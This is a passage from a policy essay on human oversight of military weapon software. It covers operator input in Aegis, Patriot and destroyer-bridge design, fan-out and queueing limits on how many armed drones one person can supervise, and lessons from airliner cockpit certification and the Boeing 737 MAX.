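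According to Ding, late input from operators causes accidents, partly because confusing displays go uncorrected when nobody who would use them in combat sees them early. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

Developers also fail to learn how crews will use a weapon. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because its software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. A count of wrongful shootdowns would leave out this failure.

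Ding compares his explanation with two older ones. Normal-accident theory attributes accidents to unexpected interactions in systems that are complex and leave little time to recover. High-reliability theory holds that organizations can prevent accidents through experience, learning and respect for expertise. To distinguish his explanation from these, Ding looks for known problems that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been fixed by better training. He also asks whether development created the complexity or the crew's difficulties.

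The Vincennes is his first case. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare readings and work out the change themselves. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written software requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours. The military software standard of the time restricted designers and users from revising the requirements together, so following it helped to keep operators out of the design process.

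A competing explanation for the false report of a descent is that Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing far away. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. Such a coincidence fits normal-accident theory, but Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers and included an alert.

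Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that later led to the loss of the Tornado. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training. This neglect is better evidence for Ding's theory than the F/A-18 case, in which radars working close together produced the false missile track. Ding accepts that normal-accident theory explains that interaction well.

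His third case is the most relevant to whether standards matter, although it involves steering rather than a weapon. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship's new bridge used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, contrary to Defense Department standards and the principles of the Navy's own human factors engineers. According to Ding, nobody consulted those engineers during the modernization. After the collision the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles.

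The last case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, is a success. The Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which developed its tools through repeated trials with users. When the surge of flights overloaded the planning tool, the team made several fixes within 12 hours, with advice from users. The operation flew out more than 120,000 people.

These cases make consulting operators late in software development a plausible cause of accidents, but they do not show how large a cause it is. The waterfall method produced much military software that never caused a famous accident. Other Aegis cruisers ran software from the same program without shooting down an airliner, so the development process cannot fully explain what happened on the Vincennes. The McCain's crew was exhausted and poorly trained, which is consistent with high-reliability theory. Ding acknowledges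 that causes overlap, that all his cases are American and that Kessel Run's success covers a single mission. A failure of Kessel Run's software could have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker, but it could not have fired a missile.

### Software that changes after the tests

Even a program that follows every standard will get little guidance on machine learning. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, points out that MIL-STD-882E contains none. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for acquisition staff, lists AI and autonomous weapons among the hazards that engineers must assess under the standard. The two accounts are compatible because a standard can require an assessment without explaining how to do it.

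The Air Force drafted a revision in January 2021. Its cover letter, which Green quotes, called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" because it assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. But a trained classifier whose settings no longer change can also be deterministic. The difficulty is that engineers cannot work out from its code what it will do with an unfamiliar radar track.

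Progress since then has been slow. DeLuca (2024) reports that a technical group found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, and that a new edition would follow only if a review body recommended it and senior officials approved. The Air Force was still using MIL-STD-882E in May 2026, more than five years after the draft. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a presentation on Army aviation, likewise describes policies that lack detailed guidance while the Army is adopting AI and updating software continuously.

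The measurable rules in MIL-STD-1472 still apply to a learning system, but they don't test whether the information it displays is correct. A console can meet the requirements for letter size and response time while showing a false missile label.

An update can improve the software but make the crew's decisions worse. Suppose that in a trial the old software wrongly labels 20 friendly aircraft as missiles. The crew knows its usual mistakes and rejects 18 of the labels, so two aircraft are lost. In the same trial, the retrained software mislabels only ten, but the mistakes are of an unfamiliar kind, so the crew rejects just three of the labels and seven aircraft are lost. Only a test of the crew and software together would reveal this problem, because a test of the software alone would show that its errors had halved.

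Reports from the field could catch some of these cases. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposal to Congress that would let military and contractor staff report AI systems that cause unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, or perform much worse than before. A crew could then report a near miss after an update, though the new software would already be in use by then.

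Repeating operator trials before each release would be safer, but it would slow down the method that Ding recommends. The Kessel Run team could correct a planning tool in 12 hours because it did not have to retrain and retest missile crews. A standard for weapons would have to specify which changes can go out immediately and which must wait for a trial, and even a small change in the code can make a large difference to the operator.

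## How many armed drones can one operator supervise?

Directive 3000.09 doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise, so a design standard on workload would have to set a limit. In simulator studies, one person has handled from one to about 15 drones, depending mostly on how much of the work the software did. The number falls sharply when the operator has to look closely at what each drone has found, which is the most important part of the job before a weapon fires.

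### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise effectively. Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds before it needs help, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to deal with it. While that drone flies unattended, she has time to help six others, so she can look after seven in all. With $NT$ for the neglect time (how long a drone can do without her) and $IT$ for the interaction time (how long she spends on it), the formula is:

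$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = \frac{120}{20} + 1 = 7$$

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived this from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, here 20 seconds in every 140, or one seventh. They defined neglect time as the time until the robot's performance drops below an acceptable minimum, so whoever sets that minimum affects the answer. They also warned that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. If supervising several drones instead of one raises interaction time from 20 to 30 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls to five.

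The "+1" is right only if a drone keeps doing useful work while the operator attends to it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long a robot stays active after a command, including any time the operator is still busy with it. If a drone hovers while it waits for instructions, the operator in the example still serves seven drones, but only six are working at any moment.

The formula also assumes that she attends to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting, $WT$. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. With 20 seconds of waiting per interaction, the result is:

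$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1 = \frac{120}{20 + 20} + 1 = 4$$

This correction works better for delays caused by unnoticed problems than for delays caused by queues. While a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, and the formula has already counted that work, whereas the time before she notices a problem is lost. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on the number of drones, not as a prediction of how many a person will manage.

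### What operators managed in experiments

To see how much time the waits take up, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were officers or trainee officers, but none had operated drones in service. Each person used one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest version listed the schedule in a table, while the most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

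Problems that the operators had not noticed caused much longer delays than queues did, averaging 264 seconds compared with 35. These figures are apparently totals for a session. In the harder sessions, accounting for the delays reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, by between 36% and 67%. The reduction was smallest for the version that fired by itself, so automation helped, but its users still overlooked drones that needed their attention. Another version warned of busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones.

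These percentages are rough, because only three people used each version and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Everyone supervised four drones, and the researchers calculated the limits from the waiting times rather than by adding drones until someone failed.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) did add drones in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, and their participants were experienced military operators. Five of them monitored the technical condition of simulated drones, such as the state of the engine. With a paper checklist, supervising five drones exhausted them in less than an hour. When the screen showed a single warning icon for each drone on a map, they managed 15 to 17. The same five people tried each new version at least a month after the last, so practice may explain part of the gain. The result is still good evidence that a better interface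 can greatly increase how many drones one person can monitor.

The researchers then added graphs that helped operators find the cause of a fault. The time this took fell from 13 minutes on average to less than five in nearly all cases. But operators spent more of their time on faults, and the number of drones they could supervise dropped to ten.

Operators managed far fewer drones when they had to interpret video, even without having to decide whether to fire. Ten experienced operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. With better tools and only a building to watch, one person could handle three drones, but operators given four felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds.

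Other studies also show that the number depends on the task. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier simulator studies by how much the software did. The table gives most of the results. In all the drone and missile studies, software kept the vehicle in stable flight.

| What one person supervised | Who handled navigation | Who made mission decisions | Most vehicles handled |
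|---|---|---|---|
| A small drone, without aids | Human | Human | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software, with human approval | Human | 2 |
| Remotely operated vehicles looking for targets | Software, with human approval or a veto | Software, with human approval | 4 |
| Combat drones | Software, with human approval | Software, with human approval | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, with human approval | Human, from the software's options or suggestion | 5 |
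| Munitions searching a wide area | Software alone | Software, with human approval or a veto | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Software, with a human veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with human approval | 12 |

Operators handled more than five vehicles only where software navigated by itself or with a human able to veto its choices. The Tomahawk study had the highest number of vehicles, and a person still approved the mission decisions, which is encouraging for supporters of human approval. But Tomahawks are fast and fly one way, so the operator has little time to do more than choose among goals. The reviewers assigned the levels of automation after the studies were done, and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

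That is a loose standard for weapons. In the study that limited operators to four combat drones, the operators had become used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and they attacked more objects that were not targets at higher levels of automation. An observer who counted only completed missions could have rated them highly.

### Twenty drones that ask to fire

Fan-out treats every interaction alike, whether the operator is changing a route or approving an attack. A limit meant to prevent wrongful attacks should start from the time an operator needs to check a target.

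Suppose 20 armed drones search an area and each sends the operator one request to fire every ten minutes. She needs 45 seconds to check a request properly by studying the images, looking for civilians and confirming where friendly forces are. On average two requests arrive each minute, so she has 90 seconds of work per minute. She must either let the requests pile up or cut each check to 30 seconds and never pause.

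Researchers call the share of time an operator is busy her utilization. For $N$ drones in this example it is:

$$U = \frac{N \times 45}{600}$$

With 13 drones the operator would be busy 97.5% of the time, and with 14 she could not keep up. If a rule allowed her to be busy at most 70% of the time, she could supervise nine drones, which would keep her busy 67.5% of the time. A tenth would raise this to 75%.

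The evidence for a cap of exactly 70% is thin. Cummings and Mitchell write that operators perform significantly worse above this level and cite three earlier studies, at least one of which Cummings co-wrote, but they did not test the claim themselves. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer. That supports some cap, but it doesn't show that performance drops suddenly at 70%. The figure also comes from work on supervising vehicles in general, and deciding whether to kill someone may tire people sooner.

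Queueing theory gives a separate reason to leave the operator some spare time. If requests arrive at random and each check takes $S$ seconds, the average wait before a check begins is:

$$W = S \times \frac{U}{2(1-U)}$$

The average wait is 47 seconds with nine drones and almost three and a half minutes with 12, which keep her busy 90% of the time. The right cap depends on how long a request can safely wait, because the formula has no threshold at 70%. A 47-second wait may not matter for a parked missile launcher, but a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 650 metres in that time and may have driven from an empty road into a village.

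The average also hides busy moments. Even with nine drones, three or more requests would arrive within the same minute about four times an hour. Combat would probably be worse, because drones that fly together tend to find the same convoy at the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, calculates that one person helping ten laboratory robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

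### How can one person command hundreds?

Military programmes have aimed for much larger numbers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set a goal of launching 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area in its OFFSET programme (Brown, 2023). *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown's study of the field exercises, found that vehicles got in each other's way, which kept some from completing their tasks. The size of such a swarm therefore depends on physical space as well as the operator's attention.

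*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes one team's system for OFFSET, explains how a person can direct so many. The operator's workload grows in proportion to the number of robots if each needs its own command, but much more slowly if she can command a whole group and rely on the software to divide up the tasks. For example, if she spends 60 seconds on a command to 30 robots, she spends only two seconds per robot. The paper reports that operators in earlier work had commanded between eight and 12 robots at once.

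Group commands work well for an order such as "search these six streets", because the software can decide which robot takes which street, but they don't work for checking targets. If 30 drones each find a different vehicle, the operator has 30 scenes to examine, and a single order to attack would approve all of them without a proper look at any. A trial in which one person directs 100 drones is therefore evidence about giving orders, but little evidence of how many targets that person could check.

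Recent research on unarmed drones gives lower numbers. *FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose the size of a fleet of inspection drones, with times measured in three pilot studies. Each drone needed the operator about once every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control 38, and relaunching a recharged drone only five. These times work out at roughly ten drones per operator, for tasks less demanding than deciding whether to fire.

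The length of a trial matters too. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. An operator who can supervise ten drones in a short demonstration might not be able to supervise that many at the end of a night shift.

According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, by 2007 Raytheon was promoting a system that let one operator control several aircraft, and QinetiQ had demonstrated control of several drones from a fast jet. Aerospace America reports that military supervisors already track more than one tactical drone at a time. These examples don't show how well operators checked targets. To show that, a maker would have to publish how often the drones prompted operators for a decision, how long operators looked at each prompt, and how many of the wrong targets planted in the trial they rejected.

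### Should a rule count drones or decisions?

A fixed limit, such as nine armed drones per operator, is easy to write and inspect. But the number of drones that the same person can handle with the same equipment can vary widely depending on the task.

In Olsen and Wood's experiment, the number of robots one person could keep active depended on the surroundings, the interface and the robots' speed. Groups of eight people raced each other for prize money, each guiding up to 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. When obstacles filled 35% of the maze, people kept an average of 5.1 of the most capable robots active. With the same robots and controls, the average was 9.1 when obstacles filled only 22%. A lower screen resolution, which forced people to scroll around the denser maze, reduced the average from 5.1 to 4.0. Slowing the robots down raised the number that people could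 keep active.

A ratio based on the easier maze would have overloaded people in the harder one. Similarly, nine drones that each need a firing decision every ten minutes over open country might each need one every three minutes over a town. Those decisions would then take up 225% of the operator's time, even though the ratio still complied with the rule.

A cap on decisions per minute adjusts to this. With 45-second checks and a 70% limit on busy time, it would allow 0.93 decisions per minute, or 56 an hour. The console could count requests and hold back any above the cap. Delaying requests would be easier for an attack drone than for a missile battery, because the drone can usually circle for another minute, while the battery can't delay an incoming missile. But the target may move away or the drone may run short of power, so commanders would often want an exception.

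The cap works only if it allows enough time for each check. If a maker persuaded the regulator that 15 seconds was enough, the cap would triple to 2.8 decisions per minute. Operators' usual checking times in service would be a poor guide, because people check requests more briefly once they are used to approving them. It would be better to base the time on trials in which some proposed targets are wrong and operators have to catch them. A single average would still be too short for some cases, because a van beside a market takes longer to check than a tank alone in a desert.

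Automation can defeat both kinds of rule. Suppose a manufacturer wants one operator to run all 20 drones, but a rule caps her busy time at 70%. The manufacturer changes the software so that the drones send her only the one target in ten that the software identifies with low confidence, and attack the rest without her approval. She now receives two requests every ten minutes and is busy 15% of the time. The fleet meets the cap, but nobody checks nine-tenths of the attacks.

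In the next version, the drones don't ask at all. The operator spends 45 seconds marking out an area for each drone, which then searches it for two hours and attacks whatever matches its target list. By the original formula, one person could supervise 161 of these drones:

$$FO = \frac{7200}{45} + 1 = 161$$

The operator would not have looked at a single target. She would have made zero decisions per minute, which satisfies any cap on that rate. A regulator who saw only the workload figures would conclude that this was the safest of the three versions.

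A veto can hide the same problem. Suppose the software announces each attack and goes ahead after 30 seconds unless the operator objects. She nominally supervises every attack, but a proper check takes 45 seconds, so the drone will fire before she finishes, even if she has only one drone to watch. A longer delay would let her finish some checks, but at two attacks a minute, an operator who is busy 70% of the time can check fewer than half of the attacks. The others go ahead unless she vetoes them without checking them.

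A better rule would limit attacks instead of requests. A fleet could not carry out more attacks per minute than its operators have time to check, whether or not the software sends them a request. The 20 drones in the example would then need three operators. But adding operators creates other problems. When Porat and colleagues compared teams of three with single operators who had extra software tools, the teams missed 1% of vehicles entering and leaving a building, compared with 3% for single operators. But the teams reported 25% of vehicles more than once, compared with 8%, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half. With armed drones, a duplicate report could send two drones after the same truck.

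Even this rule only ensures that operators have time to check. To ensure that they check, regulators would also have to require a person to approve each attack, which for these drones amounts to a ban on automatic mode. Governments that want drones to keep attacking when an enemy jams their radio links would probably object, because operators could not see the targets they had to approve.

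## Could weapon interfaces be certified as airliner cockpits are?

A program manager can drop a military display rule from a weapons contract, but an airliner maker can't opt out of cockpit certification. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, a government regulator has to accept the maker's evidence that ordinary crews can use the cockpit safely. Supporters of design standards for weapons can therefore cite civil aviation as a working example of a binding rule against design-induced error. Much of the certification method would suit a missile console, but the conditions that make it work, such as open investigation and a regulator that doesn't use the product itself, are harder to copy.

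### What the maker must show

The US rule is *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, in the federal aviation regulations. Under the version in the eCFR in August 2026, a company seeking approval must show that trained crew members can safely do every task the equipment is for. Controls and information must be clear, and the crew must be able to reach and use them as quickly as the task demands. If safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene.

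The last and most unusual requirement is that the equipment must, "to the extent practicable", help crews manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. A maker can't defend a design by saying that a good pilot wouldn't have made the mistake. The rule excludes only malicious or reckless acts, acts under duress, and lapses of skill in flying by hand.

Europe adopted a nearly identical rule, CS 25.1302, in 2007, six years before the United States. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, acknowledged in its guidance to that version, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, that designs known to cause errors had previously been approved because training or procedures were supposed to make up for them. It now considered that reasoning often inappropriate. The Patriot's makers and the Army relied on much the same reasoning.

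Such a rule could catch problems like those in two of the shootdowns. The clause on the effects of actions addresses the mistake behind the "ready" order to the Patriot batteries in 2003. On the Gettysburg, a fault left outdated IFF returns on the display. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) recommends designs that remove misleading information, such as an airport map that stops showing the aircraft's own position when the position data are invalid.

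The maker starts by listing everything the crew uses and the tasks they do with it, then rates each item by how new it is, how complex it is, and how closely it interacts with other systems. A familiar knob may need only a written statement that it matches one already in service. New and complex features need trials, which the FAA divides into "evaluations" and "tests". The company usually runs evaluations without an official present and then reports the results. Tests use equipment that matches the final design, and an official watches them.

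A separate rule requires the maker to show that the proposed number of pilots can handle the workload, so a company that wants two pilots instead of three has to prove that two are enough. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent requirement for weapon operators.

The regulator can reject the maker's plan, ask for more evidence or demand a design change, even if the maker followed the official guidance. In the end it can withhold the type certificate, which the aircraft needs to enter airline service.

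### How the trials work

EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* sets out a method for testing the cockpit features that need the most scrutiny. The manufacturer recruits crew members who resemble the future users and trains them on the equipment. It tells them the trial is testing the cockpit rather than them, but doesn't tell them which failures to expect. The crew then fly realistic scenarios, usually in a simulator, while cameras record them and the displays. Observers note errors, hesitation, remarks and odd workarounds.

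Afterwards the observers interview the crew without leading questions. EASA does not accept questionnaires alone, because people are not aware of all their errors. For each error the maker records whether anyone noticed it, how they recovered and what might have caused it. It then decides whether to change the design, the procedures or the training. EASA also warns that one trial at the very end is generally not enough. Hawley and Ding criticize weapons programs for relying on a single late trial.

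The choice of pilots matters because a company's own test pilots know the aircraft too well. GAMA, the industry association for makers of smaller aircraft, advises in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) that a test pilot who worked on the design or the scenarios should not take part as a subject. It also recommends that the sample include pilots near the minimum experience for the aircraft as well as some with more than 3,000 hours.

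GAMA recommends three to five crews, in line with EASA's guidance. This is enough to find common traps but not rare ones. If a display misleads a fraction $p$ of crews, the chance that it misleads at least one of $n$ crews in a trial is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A trial with five crews has a 97% chance of revealing an interface flaw that leads half of all crews into error. The chance falls to 41% if the flaw affects one crew in ten, and to 5% if it affects one in a hundred.

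### Finding the rare errors

Aviation finds rare design traps mostly after aircraft enter service. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a mistake that crews make once in 100,000 flights will happen hundreds of times a year. EU law requires crews to report listed safety events within 72 hours and largely protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. In the United States, operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, and NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976. Airlines also share data voluntarily, and the FAA has told Congress about a collection of more than 30 million digital flight records.

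The NTSB investigates accidents but does not certify aircraft, which is the FAA's job. This separation is as important as the reporting, because a regulator that approved a bad display has a motive to blame the crew. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA has to respond.

A weapon produces far less evidence than an airliner does. Patriot's few engagements in 2003 could reveal only very common errors. But batteries track friendly aircraft every day without firing. An army could require crews to report each time the software or an operator misidentified one as a threat, which would give investigators many more cases than shootdowns do. Crews would make these mistakes in calm conditions, though, and may make different ones under attack.

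### Airbus and Boeing

A rule like 25.1302 sets out what a cockpit must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. American and European regulators have therefore approved two quite different kinds of automation. On a modern Airbus, the computers normally block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. A Boeing 777 resists such commands, but a pilot can override it by pushing hard enough.

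Each design has led to accidents in which the crew misunderstood the automation. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped their protection against stalling. One pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. When the measured speed fell too low, the computers treated it as invalid and silenced the stall warning. The warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to be a mistake.

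In 2013 the pilots of an Asiana Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed, but an earlier selection had put it in a mode that would not. They noticed too late, and the plane hit the sea wall, killing three people. Their error was much like that of the imaginary battery operator who mistook the engagement mode.

These crashes show that competent makers with different ideas of the pilot's role can each build in their own kind of error. They do not show that the rule fails, because both aircraft types entered service in the 1990s, before either version of it. Kahn and colleagues compared the two companies and concluded that no single design philosophy is perfect. They recommend that makers apply one consistently and explain any departure from it to existing users.

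This suggests that a standard for weapons needn't require a single console design. But two approved consoles could still be dangerous if crews move between them and an operator's silence permits firing on one but blocks it on the other.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the hardest case for anyone who wants to copy civil certification. The FAA approved it in March 2017, and Bellamy (2019) reports that 346 people died when a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019.

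Both began with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In its later review, the FAA listed three safety issues with MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, could repeat its command, and had too much authority over the tail. When the sensor failed on the two flights, MCAS kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

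Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a movement and start to counter it within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar movement in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests also produced the movement without the false sensor reading behind it, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings that this fault set off on the two flights, including a violently shaking control column. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

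The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. A panel of regulators from ten countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), examined how this had worked. According to AIN (2019), it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's plans properly. It also found "undue pressures" on Boeing staff who were supposed to act for the FAA. The Peninsula quotes the panel's finding that the FAA had "very few human factors and human system integration experts" on its certification staff.

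Feedback from aircraft in service was also too slow to prevent the second crash. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* describes an emergency directive that the FAA issued nine days after the first crash, telling crews how to handle a runaway tail surface. The fleet kept flying, although an FAA analysis the following month projected about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. The Ethiopian crew cut the electric power to the tail surface, as the procedure required, but could not move it by hand at high speed, and they crashed. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

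Opponents of design standards can fairly argue that if the most experienced aviation regulator approved the original MCAS on an airliner, despite the risk to passengers and the scrutiny of the world's press, a defence ministry would probably approve something worse. Supporters can reply that Boeing and the FAA failed to test an assumption that the certification process already allowed them to test. The aftermath also favours the supporters. Regulators kept the 737 MAX out of service in the United States for 20 months until Boeing had redesigned MCAS, whereas the US Army kept Patriot in service after it shot down friendly aircraft and for years did not substantially lengthen operator training.

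### What the reforms had changed by 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew. Two further versions of the Boeing 737 MAX were going to miss that deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

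In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, the U.S. Congress renewed parts of the 2020 law and added training for the delegated staff. Delegation remains, and GAMA's guidance still allows company test pilots to run certification tests and find, on the regulator's behalf, that a design complies.

Progress on the assumption at the centre of the crashes has been slower. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop robust methods for checking how quickly pilots recognise and respond to dangerous failures. FlightGlobal's *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification* reports that EASA has proposed a structured method. But in December 2025, almost seven years after the second crash, GAMA wrote that neither industry nor regulators had detailed guidance on choosing representative pilots. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* still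 listed the FAA's work on mandated changes among the matters Congress might examine.

By August 2026 Congress was also considering a bipartisan bill to streamline certification for new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). The bill may be sensible, since approval has taken years, but it also suggests that pressure to certify aircraft faster returns within a few years of a disaster, even in peacetime.

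### What would carry over to weapons?

Enemies adapt to a weapon's design, unlike the ice, noise and broken sensors that an airliner's designers face. If an air-defence battery passes its trials against fast, high-flying decoys, the other side can send slow, low ones. A certificate for a weapon would therefore go out of date, and the trials would need a team whose job is to fool the crew. This matters less for the simplest requirements, because an operator needs to know the engagement mode and the state of her sensors whatever the enemy sends.

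Secrecy would interfere mostly with the feedback from accidents. Airlines around the world can read the report on a crash and check their own aircraft. A full report on a shootdown may reveal what a radar can't see, and the Navy heavily redacted its account of the Gettysburg. Investigators with security clearance could still send their findings to every crew that uses the weapon. But outsiders could not check whether the ministry had acted on those findings, and much of the pressure to reform in the MAX case came from outsiders.

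A military regulator belongs to the state that wants the weapon, whereas the FAA does not run an airline. Foreign regulators can also act independently of the FAA, and several countries grounded the 737 MAX before it did. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* explains that a foreign regulator later widened its review from MCAS to the entire flight control system and drew its own conclusions instead of relying on the FAA's. No foreign regulator has this power over a weapon that a state builds for itself. Export customers have some, since they can refuse to buy a weapon until their own crews have tried it.

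Software updates are less of an obstacle to certification than they first appear. Civil certification is slow, and no army at war would ground its drones for 20 months. But after a change, EASA requires the maker to examine only the affected items and how they fit with the rest, and a trial needs as few as three crews. A military with a simulator and crews on call might run a trial in a few days, which is fast enough for monthly updates but not daily ones. It could not safely skip the trials by approving the display once and the recognition software separately, because features approved separately may not work together, as the FAA warns applicants.

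A bigger problem is that both rules assume a qualified crew. GAMA expects trial participants to hold a professional pilot's licence and to be qualified on a similar aircraft, and in the United States an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying. EASA wants participants trained well enough to exclude lack of training as a cause of their errors. Using trained participants makes sense for finding flaws in a cockpit, but it would hide the kind of problem Patriot's inexperienced crews had. A weapon's trials should instead use people with only as much training as its operators will have in the sixth month of a war, which might be two or three weeks. If the participants fail, the state has to simplify the console, train operators for longer or restrict the modes they may use.

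Finally, the people at risk are different. An airline pilot is on board with her passengers, who can choose another airline. The victims of a mistaken attack may be foreign civilians who have no influence on the state that certified the weapon, and their deaths may not even enter its records. Someone has to explain a plane crash, but a drone operator who approves an attack on the wrong truck may never learn of her mistake. Mandatory reporting would therefore work best for mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, whose loss somebody always notices. It would work much worse for attacks on the ground, unless the military also had to investigate reports from residents, journalists and aid groups.

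These differences all concern evaluating people who use a machine. Cummings proposes certifying the weapon instead of its operator. That would avoid the question of training, but enemies would still adapt and states would still inspect themselves.

### A military regulator: the Military Aviation Authority

Britain has come closest to building a civil-style regulator inside its armed forces. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government asked to investigate, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety assessment had been a paper exercise full of errors. The manufacturer had prepared it, an outside adviser had endorsed it and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. He also found that cost cuts and reorganization had distracted the ministry from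 safety. On his recommendation, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010.

The MAA writes the safety rules for military flying, certifies new aircraft types, approves the companies that design and maintain them, and audits units. It can restrict or withdraw an approval. Its rules require crews to report safety incidents and make named senior officers, known as duty holders, personally answerable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Duty holders must halt flying if they cannot reduce that risk to a tolerable level. This goes further than Directive 3000.09, which makes nobody personally answerable for a confusing screen.

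The MAA's independence is real but limited. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also contains the military's accident investigators and is separate from the commands that buy and fly the aircraft. The investigators publish many of their reports, with some passages removed. But the regulator and the investigators have the same head, who answers to the defence secretary, and no act of Parliament guarantees their powers. A minister who badly wanted a weapon in service could change the MAA's remit, though not quietly ignore it.

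That remit mostly does not cover the decision to fire. The MAA is concerned with whether an aircraft can carry a missile safely and whether the missile will separate cleanly at launch. Commanders are responsible, under the rules of engagement, for whether the crew has identified the right target, and government lawyers review whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Another regulator in the Defence Safety Authority deals with munitions, mainly to stop them exploding in storage or in users' hands. A missile battery on the ground is not an aircraft, so the MAA would not certify its console as it certifies a cockpit.

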